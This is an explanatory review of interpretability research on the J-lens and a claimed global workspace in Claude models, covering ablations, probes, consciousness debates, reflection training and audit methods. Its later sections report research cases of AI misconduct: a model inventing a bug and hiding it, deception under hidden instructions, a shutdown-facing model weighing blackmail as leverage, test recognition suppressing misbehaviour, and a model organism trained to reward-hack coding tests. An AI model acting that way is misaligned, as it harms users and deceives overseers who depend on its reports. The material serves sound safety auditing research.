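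The readout can also include a word for a property that the text doesn't have. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. They ran similar tests on tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's J-lens score by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for the property itself and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction moved this probe's score by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas text that really had the property moved it by three to six. Conversely, sentences in the past tense moved the tense probe's score by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. So "Python" in a readout can mean either that the code is Python or that the model is imagining it to be.

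### Ablating the J-space in fourteen tasks

Testing one piece of information at a time can't show how much of a model's ability depends on the J-space. The Anthropic researchers therefore removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, across a band of layers. They left in place any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying what it was about to say. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation, which differed in the range of layers they covered.

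Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it changed the predicted next token much less. The changed predictions that the researchers give as examples depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still wrote plausible but more generic text.

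They then tested fourteen tasks. Five were essentially unaffected even by heavy ablation:

- multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark)
- picking the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable English

On seven other tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did without ablation. These tasks were decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions, answering two-step questions, translating, and writing sonnets.

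The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems, from the GSM8K benchmark. The model was much more robust to ablation when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written working gives later forward passes the intermediate results as text, which the ablation doesn't change, so each pass has less to compute internally.

The researchers interpret the pattern as a difference between shallow processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks also differ in how the model has to answer. In the five that survived, the model selects from options, labels a text or copies part of it, while in most of those that failed, it has to produce the answer itself. The trivia questions and many of the exam questions both test factual knowledge, yet only the exam questions come with a list of options. A simple check would be to ask the same trivia questions with and without options.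 The ablation might also hurt longer answers in a way that has little to do with reasoning. At each position it spares only the likely next tokens, so it can remove words the model plans to write a little later, which would matter for a translation or a sonnet.

### Tracing what the lens can't name

Ablation shows which tasks get worse but not where the missing computation happens. To locate it, the Anthropic researchers built an attribution graph in which they split each activation into a few J-lens vectors, which became named nodes, and a remainder, which became an unnamed node. They then calculated how much each node affected later ones, holding attention fixed as in the earlier graphs.

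For the calculation "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the graph of Sonnet 4.5 has named nodes for 21, 42 and 49. The node for 42 receives input from 21 and from "doubled". The digits 2 and 7 have no named nodes and contribute only through the remainders at their own positions. The remainder at the 7 strongly affects 49 in late layers. The node for 21 receives some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at "17", but none from the 4. This fits the results of swapping the inputs.

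Most of the influence on the output passes through the remainder nodes, so the graph is much less complete than one built from a learned dictionary. It shows where unnamed information enters the calculation, but identifying that information requires another method, such as a probe or an SAE. The sparse decomposition also sometimes picks an entry that is close to the right one but wrong, so the researchers grouped entries such as "twent", 26 and 29 under the node for 21. They also selected which part of the graph to publish.

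### Concepts without a single-token name

Some gaps arise because the J-lens's vocabulary contains only single tokens. If the unspoken step in a question is photosynthesis, the J-lens can show at most "phot". The Anthropic researchers tested the lens on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate concepts had names of one to four tokens. It recovered single-token concepts well but did much worse as the names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help.

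The template lens, which the researchers also used for swapping composers, performed about equally well at every length. It starts from the average activation μ_w just before a word w would appear, and computes

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose an activation has two independent entries with variances of 81 and 1, and μ_w differs from μ by (9, 1). Each entry then differs by one standard deviation. Ignoring λ, t_w is (1/9, 1), so a change of one standard deviation in either entry has the same effect on the word's score.

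Stein's lemma would make this vector nearly the same as the J-lens vector for a single-token word if activations were Gaussian, but they aren't. The template lens also has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. A few words scored highly on many unrelated transcripts, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, and someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

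The oracle lens removes the need for a fixed vocabulary by using two additional trained models. The first, the reconstructor, learns to turn a phrase into a template vector, and the researchers then freeze it. The second, the oracle, learns by reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors can rebuild the activation as a nonnegative sum. Unlike the reconstructor in a natural-language autoencoder, the frozen reconstructor can't adapt to false descriptions. The researchers therefore suspect that the oracle lens fabricates less than the autoencoder does, but they haven't measured this.

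On a prompt with faulty code, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed" before the model had written anything about the error. These phrases identify both the mistake and its consequence, which would be hard to work out from separate words. At most positions, however, the lens's phrases predict the upcoming text. Phrases that describe the situation typically appear at punctuation, line breaks and the ends of messages.

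A larger vocabulary may not make every list of top tokens readable. When the tokens make no sense, the cause could be noise from averaging the Jacobians, a concept without a single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognize. The lens may also be unreliable in early layers. An unreadable list is therefore better treated as missing data than as a sign that nothing is happening.

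### Which entity fills which role

A list containing "doctor", "lawyer" and "treated" doesn't show who treated whom. The J-space component might still contain this information, for example in the relative amounts of its vectors, even if the ranked words don't show it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had been trained to follow instructions.

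The researchers wrote 600 sets of four sentences. In one set, either the doctor treats the lawyer or the lawyer treats the doctor, and each version appears in both the active and the passive. The doctor is named first in one of the two sentences for each version, so word order alone doesn't reveal who treated whom. After each sentence, the model completed "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". The researchers compared the two possible answers using log(P(doctor)/P(lawyer)), which is positive when the model gives "doctor" the higher probability. In this set, it averaged 8.56 when the doctor did the treating and −1.69 when the lawyer did, so the model distinguished the two roles.

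They then trained linear probes to predict the role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They compared probes on the whole activation, on its J-space component with up to 16 J-lens vectors, and on the remainder. As a control, they projected the activation onto a random subspace of the same rank. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
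|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Non-J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The J-space component did slightly worse than the random subspace in all three models, and more flexible probes didn't reverse this. But the probes may not have learned a general direction for "the one who acts". When the researchers tested them on a pair of people left out of the training data, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance even for the whole activation. At the token naming the person, the whole activation scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on new pairs, and the J-space component stayed close to 0.5. In Qwen, however, the random subspace scored 0.713, better than the whole activation it came from. With only three pairs of people, these transfer scores are too erratic to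 conclude much from.

A bigger limitation is that the question came after the sentence, so at the positions tested, nothing in the model's input had indicated that it would be asked about roles. In Anthropic's experiments, "adjective" entered the readout only when a question asking for the part of speech came before the passage. The probes show that roles are largely absent from the J-space by default, but roles might also enter it when the question comes first. We would need to repeat the test in that order to find out.

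Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They fitted a direction from the average gradient of one person's score minus the other's, and added or subtracted it at the person's token. In a comparison on Gemma-3-12B, this moved the log ratio by +0.94 or −0.99, while a random direction moved it by −0.01. But a push that simply promotes "doctor" would also move the ratio, and by the same amount whoever did the treating. In the set above, the ratio differs by 10.25 between the two roles. Changing the roles should have narrowed this gap, because making the doctor the one who acts changes nothing in sentences where the doctor already acts. In all three models, the push affected the gap no more than a control push along the direction for someone not in the sentence.

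We can learn little about the J-space in particular from this result. The researchers fitted the direction on whole activations. It measures an average effect on a word's score, much as a J-lens vector does, so we should expect it to promote the word. Their edits may also have been too weak. In a separate check, they swapped the J-lens amounts of two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have shifted the answer towards the new person, but the probability moved by less than half a percentage point in every model.

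By contrast, ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors at the person's token, in a single layer, reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent. Its accuracy stayed at 92 percent on a comparison question about which of the two people fitted a professional description. Random ablation did almost no damage specific to roles. The result held for a second J-lens and for the R-lens, a variant that computes the backward pass differently.

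In Qwen, accuracy on roles fell only slightly, from 79.0 to 76.8 percent. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 88.3 to 73.6 percent, but accuracy on the comparison question fell too. Dawlah and colleagues count both models as having no damage specific to roles, but the Gemma-3-12B result is better described as inconclusive.

So at least one model needs something in the J-space to work out roles, even though a probe can hardly read the roles from it. The J-space might supply the person's identity while the rest of the activation supplies the role, so that losing either would stop the model from connecting the two. The comparison question makes this less likely, since it also requires the person's identity. Whatever the explanation, someone who sees "user", "model" and "deceive" in a list can't tell who is planning to deceive whom.

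### What makes a computation automatic

The Anthropic researchers contrast flexible reasoning with tasks that don't need the J-space. They call these tasks "automatic", by analogy with things people do without thinking, such as speaking grammatically. But most people would have to count to break a line after 46 characters. The researchers accept that the analogy is only partial, and suggest that one could define an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't depend on the J-space.

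With that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is circular, and no experiment could contradict it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that the workspace hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions about the lens, but warns against reading too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. This is a particular risk with the labels "automatic" and "flexible", because either one is easy to justify after seeing the result.

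The Anthropic paper also suggests that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that depends on the context, though this could turn out to be wrong. Text with fixed line widths always requires the same operation on the line length, so a model can learn a dedicated circuit for it. Hardly any text requires the first letter of the line length, so the model has to combine two abilities on the spot. The proposal explains the results on language and line length well, but it is harder to reconcile with Llama's decision about the calculator's answer, which also depends on the context. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

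To make the distinction predictive, we would need a measure of automaticity that doesn't use the lens. We could estimate how often the training data requires a given operation on a given kind of information, rank a set of tasks by that frequency before testing them, then check whether the ranking predicts the damage from ablation.

A more direct experiment would vary the amount of practice on the same task. One could train a model on many examples of giving the first letter of a line's length, and check at intervals whether swapping the forties for the sixties still changes "F" to "S". If practice makes a computation automatic in the proposed sense, the swap should gradually stop working while the model still answers correctly. The same process could hide misbehaviour that a model has practised often enough. If the swap still worked after extensive training, practice alone would not move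 a computation out of the J-space.

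## Judging whether the active concepts form a shared workspace

The idea that practised computations bypass the J-space comes from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain that goes back to the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, for example for vision, language and movement, and they mostly can't use one another's results. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared store, the workspace, which broadcasts it to all these processes for use in speech, reasoning and action. The workspace holds very little at a time, so possible contents compete for entry. Entry is also abrupt. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, the brain's response either dies away or jumps to a strong, widespread and lasting state. Neuroscientists call this jump ignition.

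### What Anthropic claims

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes five properties of a shared workspace to the J-space. The model can report the J-space's contents, change them on instruction, reason with them, apply many different operations to the same content, and do routine processing without the J-space. The researchers chose the J-lens vectors for the first property alone and then tested for the others. They also claim that the J-space is structured like a workspace, in that it is active only in the middle layers, has a limited capacity, and exchanges information with unusually many parts of the network.

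The researchers don't claim that a language model contains everything the workspace theory describes. They haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate, self-contained processors. Information also passes through a model's layers only once, whereas signals in the brain loop back and can sustain a thought.

The researchers' claim concerns access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on the separate question of whether Claude has subjective experience, that is, whether it feels like anything to have that information. Philosophers disagree about how access consciousness and subjective experience are related.

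Swaps and ablations provide most of the evidence on reporting, reasoning and routine processing. Control, broadcast and ignition need experiments of their own.

### Holding a concept in mind

To test control, the Anthropic researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" topped the J-lens list in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Other layers showed words for the mental act, such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write. In another version, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a text. After a line of 40 characters, the list included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43.

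The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. When the prompt told the models to think about it, the concept reached the top of the list at some layer and position in a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the instruction, because the prompt without one doesn't mention the concept. Merely mentioning the concept made it appear nearly as often as asking the model to focus on it, so most of the effect is priming. Character counting was an exception, but its results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction, with the share of correct counts among the top-ranked numbers in Opus 4.5 ranging from 14 to 56 percent.

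Suppression gives better evidence of control. Telling a model that a concept was irrelevant to the task reduced the concept's presence well below its level after a bare mention. This happened in every model, though the presence never fell to zero, so the models can keep a concept out of the J-space to some degree. When told not to think about the concept, however, they showed it about as often as after a bare mention. People have the same difficulty when told not to think of a white bear. The test with JavaScript and Python also suggests that instructions affect the J-space in particular, because the instruction to imagine the code as Python hardly changed the rest of the activation.

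### Measuring broadcast

The Anthropic researchers measured how strongly J-lens vectors spread to later layers at the same token position and, through attention, to later positions.

For the first, they took a direction v of length one, fed it to the MLP in the next layer, and compared the length of the output with the typical result for random directions:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(u)‖ over random directions u

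A gain of 1 means that the MLP responds to v no more strongly than to a random direction. J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1 in the early layers and up to roughly 10 in the workspace layers. The directions that individual MLP neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. Among SAE features, those that most strongly favoured a few words had the highest gain, and the top 1 percent exceeded the J-lens vectors in the early workspace layers. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses.

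A large response could come from only a few neurons, so the researchers also checked how widely the connections spread. They sorted SAE features into six equal groups by how strongly they favoured a few words, then found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would match 17 percent of the neurons. In the early workspace layers, the most word-like group matched up to 42 percent and the least word-like group 6 percent. For output weights, the same preference peaked in the late workspace layers. Many neurons seem to read from the J-space soon after it forms, and many seem to write to it shortly before the output.

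To study transport between positions, the researchers examined W_OV, the matrix each attention head applies to the information it moves. They checked whether W_OV lengthens J-lens vectors more than random directions, and whether it keeps them distinct. For the second check, they took each J-lens vector v and ranked all J-lens vectors by their similarity to W_OV v. The head's score for v is 1 divided by v's own rank, so third place scores 1/3. The top 1 percent of heads on both measures are the "broadcast heads". They stood out clearly from the best heads for other kinds of directions, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

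Removing the broadcast heads changed the J-space much more than the output. In the most affected layers, 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. But in the injected-thought experiment, the model's rate of naming the injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads didn't lower it.

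The fall to 0.09 shows that the injected concept travels from the user's message to the answer mostly through a few heads. It doesn't show that many processes receive it, which is what broadcast means in the theory. The neuron measurements and the swap from France to China, which changed the capital, the language and the continent, are more relevant to that question.

A gain of 10 is also less surprising than it seems, because the J-lens selects directions for their downstream effect, and part of that effect passes through the next MLP. Comparing against random directions or neuron outputs doesn't control for this. The measurement also feeds the MLP one direction alone, whereas in a real forward pass the MLP receives that direction mixed with everything else in the activation.

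### Testing for ignition

The experiment with blended country names was designed to look for ignition. The Anthropic researchers used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation h had moved from its value for country B to its value for country A:

s = ⟨h − h_B, h_A − h_B⟩ / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

This share, s, is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If the activation followed the blend proportionally, raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 would require raising the proportion of A by 0.8. The researchers found that the required change was large in the early layers and fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of the model's depth. The J-space component switched from B to A over a somewhat narrower range of blends than the rest of the activation, and its switch was sharpest at an earlier layer.

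They then chose the most ambiguous blend for each pair and looked at individual sentences. In early layers, s was mostly near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space component was usually close to one country or the other, while the rest of the activation was often still in between. Somewhat later, the rest was also close to one country.

The two clusters follow from the steepness of the switch and are not separate evidence of ignition. If the switch is steep and each sentence shifts its position slightly, an intermediate blend will land on one side or the other in almost every sentence. The clusters resemble the brain's response to a stimulus at the threshold of awareness, but there the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials. A forward pass has no comparable randomness, so the variation here comes from using different sentences.

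The steepness is well established, but it may not be specific to a workspace. The researchers cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that the middle layers of language models generally hold a stable representation as the input changes and then switch abruptly. The rest of the activation also switches, slightly later.

A more basic mismatch is that the blend always contains a country, so the experiment tests which of two contents dominates, whereas ignition is about whether a content enters the workspace at all. The J-lens rankings come closer to testing this. After a few layers, countries appeared in the readout for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones, and by 38 percent of the way through the model they appeared for both.

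### Reports of experience under ablation

Language models sometimes describe having experiences, but it is hard to know whether anything in the model corresponds to these descriptions. The Anthropic researchers asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. They removed vectors only in the first third of the workspace layers because removing more tended to make the text incoherent. The smaller Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed, so they left it out.

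The ablated models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical tone. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each response on three yes-or-no questions about experiential language, and the ablation lowered the average score sharply. Control edits of the same size, at the same layers and positions, barely changed the score. The ablation had a similar but smaller effect on answers to direct questions, such as what it is like to be the model.

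The effect extended beyond the model's descriptions of itself. When asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years, the ablated models produced something closer to a log of events. The ablation also reduced experiential language in ordinary short stories, but lowered their graded writing quality only slightly.

The controls rule out general damage as the explanation, but they don't show that the original reports described a real inner state. Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58 percent of the combinations of position and layer, and "feeling" at 17 percent. Removing vectors that dispose a model to say "feeling" should make it write less about feelings, whether its own or anyone else's. The researchers conclude only that the J-space supports the model's tendency to write rich descriptions of experience. It would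 be useful to remove only the words for thinking and feeling, and then only the other active words, to see which removal changes the tone.

### What the neuroscientists accept and question

Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, think a conscious machine must be able to select a piece of information and make it available for flexible use, and must also be able to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first criterion and shows preliminary signs of the second. They accept five parallels with the theory: the J-space's reportability, its selectivity and limited capacity, its broad connections, the use of one representation in many computations, and the division between deliberate and automatic processing.

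They also see important differences. Estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items, far fewer than 25 active concepts, though they suspect redundancy inflates the 25. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They consider this difference irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. They give more weight to the lack of self-sustaining activity, since a transformer only reacts to input while the brain stays active even without a task. Processing in successive layers and feeding each written token back into the model might partly make up for this. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so they doubt it has any sense of a continuing self.

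Dehaene and Naccache proposed several tests from research on people, and Anthropic ran versions of most of them before publication:

| Test in people | Version for Claude | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli of graded strength | Blends of two country names | Abrupt switch from about 38 percent of the depth |
| Two tasks at once | Keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic | Computed answer in the readout less often |
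| Deliberately avoiding a response | Name a country other than the implied one | Early ablation impairs avoiding but not naming |
| Linking events across a delay | Predict a list's last word from its first | Ablation impairs only lists with a gap (preliminary) |
| Noticing one's own errors | Try not to think about a concept | "Damn" and words for failure in the readout |
| Noticing a break in a larger pattern | None reported | None |

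The test with a delay adapts trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another after a pause. People seem to need awareness to learn the link when the pause lasts a second or two, but not when the events overlap. In Claude's version, a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. For the last test in the table, people hear sequences such as four identical tones followed by a different one. Once this pattern is familiar, a fifth identical tone is surprising, even though the previous tones alone would suggest it. People notice this kind of surprise only when conscious.

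The result on noticing errors is the weakest in the table. The Anthropic researchers told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five of the readout in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" did in 82 percent. In the base model, before assistant training, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept. But suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be responding to the instruction rather than noticing that it failed.

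Dehaene and Naccache go further than Anthropic in interpreting the results. They say that, on a functional view of consciousness, Claude has many of the features that suggest some degree of consciousness. They expect the puzzle of subjective experience to disappear once researchers understand the functions in enough detail. They also anticipate that others will draw the opposite conclusion: if Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing, the theory must be wrong. Studying the J-space can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what having a workspace would prove.

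Their commentary is a valuable expert reading of the theory, but it isn't an independent check. They helped develop the theory being tested and discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, and Dehaene used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.

### Other theories and a weaker claim

Anthropic's collection of invited commentaries also includes one by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems. Butlin and Long co-led a widely cited 2023 survey of how scientific theories of consciousness might apply to them. Butlin and colleagues list indicator properties from several theories and check a system for each, so that the assessment doesn't depend on global workspace theory alone.

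The Anthropic paper makes a start on this, and its evidence looks different under each theory:

- Higher-order theories require a system to represent the fact that it is in a certain state. "Thinking" beside "orange" might be an example, but most readouts contain no such words.
- Attention schema theory explains reports of consciousness as descriptions of a simplified model of one's own attention. It fits the citrus experiment better, since words for concentrating appeared in earlier layers than the fruit.
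- Recurrent processing theory requires later stages to feed back to earlier ones, which doesn't happen within a forward pass. The researchers suggest that a large number of layers might serve the same purpose, but this is a conjecture about what the theory should say.

Other theories tie consciousness to biology or to a system's physical structure, and the researchers accept that their results have no bearing on those.

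Neel Nanda, who wrote the remaining commentary, thought his replication on Qwen supported some kind of working memory. This is a weaker claim than a global workspace, because a working memory has to hold intermediate results until a later step uses them but doesn't have to broadcast them widely or admit them abruptly. Swapping "spider" and "ant" would have the same effect whether the model had a working memory or a global workspace.

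### Would any text predictor look like this?

The way language models are trained offers a simpler explanation. They are rewarded only for predicting the next token, so everything useful they compute must eventually change the score of some token. We should therefore expect any trained model to have directions that favour particular words, and the J-lens would find them even if the model had no workspace.

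The Anthropic researchers offer much the same explanation for why the J-space consists of words. A model can act only by producing tokens, so storing intermediate results in a form close to the vocabulary is convenient. The input is also mostly words, which may strengthen the effect. They think this explains the format of the workspace and is compatible with its existence.

The training objective explains why there is a direction for "Spanish", but not why swapping it for "French" changes which author the model names while the model keeps writing in Spanish. If the direction only pushed the model towards certain outputs, we would have no reason to expect the swap to affect one and not the other. The objective also doesn't predict that a small set of attention heads will specialize in carrying these directions.

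However, some evidence is hard to reconcile with a single workspace for flexible thought. Swaps worked for most questions about countries, but swaps between number words failed at normal strength. In Llama, the state that determines whether the model accepts a calculator's answer was outside the J-space. The results therefore support the more modest conclusion that Claude has word-linked representations that many operations share, at least for some kinds of concept, while the evidence for ignition is weaker.

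The method also can't test whether the workspace is really made of words, because it detects only directions that affect words. The researchers acknowledge that the workspace may contain more. If their explanation of the format is right, models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Testing this would require a lens that also measures effects on the images.

### A prediction about training

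The J-lens can be useful whether or not there is a workspace. We can learn that a model is representing "spider" without knowing how strongly its MLPs amplify the word. The workspace account matters because it gives us predictions we couldn't get from a list of words alone. For example, it predicts that silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, so teaching a model what to say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even if nobody asks it to speak.

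The Anthropic researchers tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each, and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote an answer using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answer without the principles. The training rewarded only the answer, not the model's actions in the task.

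They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it summarized work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. On a scale where 0 means admitting this and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model answered.

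Better behaviour alone doesn't confirm the workspace account, because training on honest reflections could make a model more honest in other ways. The stronger evidence comes from ablating the J-lens vectors for ethical and reflective words that had become more active:

| Test | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
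| Role with hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bug, the ablation removed most of the improvement and didn't affect the original model, as the workspace account predicts. On the hidden instructions, it made both models worse, raising the trained model's score by 0.18 and the original's by 0.10, so more than half of the trained model's rise may be unrelated to the training. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original without the ablation and 0.25 lower with it, so about three quarters of the improvement survived the removal of these words. The remaining improvement may depend on other words in the J-space, or on changes the lens doesn't detect.

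## Using readouts to check a model's intentions and stated reasoning

In the reflection experiment, the researchers had trained Haiku 4.5 themselves, so they could look for the words they expected. An auditor usually doesn't know what a model has learned, and uses the readout to check whether the model plans to deceive someone, recognizes that it is being tested, or leaves something out of its written reasoning. A readout might reveal this because it comes from the activations rather than the text the model writes. But an auditor has thousands of positions and dozens of layers to search, so they can find a sinister word in almost any transcript.

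### The order of an audit

The best protection is to make every choice that could bias the result before looking at a readout:

1. Fix the positions and layers, for example the last token before the model's answer, across the workspace layers.
2. Write down the words that would count as evidence, and the rank they have to reach.
3. Read a control model on the same prompts, ideally one with the same training apart from the suspected flaw.
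4. Count how often the words appear in each model.
5. Ablate the vectors of these words, then those of unrelated words that are equally active, and compare the effects on behaviour.

Auditors should choose which words to look for before they see the readouts, because alarming words can appear by chance in a large set of entries. For a rough estimate, suppose an auditor reads the top 25 words at 20 layers for each of 1,000 positions, which makes 500,000 entries. If 100 of the vocabulary's 100,000 tokens would look alarming, and every token were equally likely to appear, about 500 entries would look alarming. Reading only the top 10 words at one position, across the same 20 layers, would give 200 entries, with an expected 0.2 alarming ones.

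Real entries, unlike random ones, depend on the text, so a transcript about fraud will produce words about fraud whatever the model intends. They also repeat across neighbouring layers and tokens, so a misleading word may appear many times in a row and look like a consistent finding.

Two case studies in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show the appeal and the risk of reading transcripts by hand. In one, from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model fails to find a bug in a codebase and decides to insert one. "Panic" appears in the readout at the comma where the model changes its plan, and "fake" appears on the verb "add", before the model has written anything about deception. In the other, the model silently replaces a tool's wrong result with the correct one. "Hiding" appears before the tool has returned anything, which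 the researchers attribute to a system prompt that describes tool calls as private. An auditor who took that early "hiding" as a sign of deceit would have been misled. In both cases, the misconduct was already visible in the transcript, so they don't show how often the same words appear in innocent transcripts.

### The blackmail test

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The Anthropic researchers read the J-lens at selected positions before the model answered. The list included "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (the first token of "blackmail") on the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" on the announcement of the shutdown. At the last position before the answer, it included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

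The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs on six prompts of this kind, even though the readout looks like a plan taking shape. People who would never commit blackmail might still think of it when reading these emails. The words are good evidence that the model understood the situation, but weak evidence of what it intended. One could check by giving the model the same emails with a harmless task, such as summarizing them. If "leverage" still appeared, it would be weak evidence of the model's intentions.

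"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readouts early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognized the scenario as artificial. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers selected the 28 tokens from the top 20 readouts on the six prompts that unambiguously referred to artificiality, including "fictional", "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing". They then ablated the J-lens vectors of these tokens at every position, throughout the workspace layers, and ran each prompt 30 times.

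The ablation reduced the share of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test from 71 percent to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, the probability of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about 1 in 10,000. But the runs come from only six prompts, so the rate could be quite different in other scenarios. In most of the ablated runs, the model still declined to blackmail, for ethical reasons unrelated to being tested.

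Part of the drop from 71 to 3 percent comes from the method itself. Removing the vectors for "scenario" and "simulation" makes it harder for the model to write that it is in one, whether or not it still recognizes the test. "Test" wasn't on the list, but its vector presumably overlaps with that of "testing". The blackmail attempts are better evidence, because the definition of a J-lens vector doesn't link any of these words to blackmail.

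Even so, the ablation could have led to blackmail in another way. "Fake", "sham" and "fals" also apply to a forged email, so removing them may have stopped the model from doubting the emails rather than the whole scenario. The model might use "hypoth" and "experiment" to think through an action before taking it. Removing 28 directions at every position, in more than half of the model's layers, could also impair its judgement.

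The researchers describe no control ablation for this experiment, although they use matched controls in others. Ablating 28 equally active words about offices and email would show how much of the effect comes from general damage. It would also help to ablate the original 28 words in a scenario the model takes to be real. If recognizing the test is what holds the model back, the ablation should make no difference there.

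### Two models with planted flaws

A method is hard to judge on a model whose intentions nobody knows, so researchers also use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. The Anthropic team applied the J-lens to two of them, this time with fixed positions, a fixed set of words and a baseline model.

The first model came from MacDiarmid and colleagues and is prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it properly. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then taught it to cheat, and it became misaligned more broadly. Safety training later made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. The Anthropic researchers compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had neither the documents nor the reinforcement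 learning.

The researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test and asked for code that passes it. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten across the workspace layers. They counted at the colon before the answer, at the word "I" when they supplied it as the answer's first word, and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer.

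The difference was clearest at "I". On a request for a credit card number validator, the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts of all three later versions contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Across the 40 prompts, the baseline's readouts at this position contained essentially none of the deception words.

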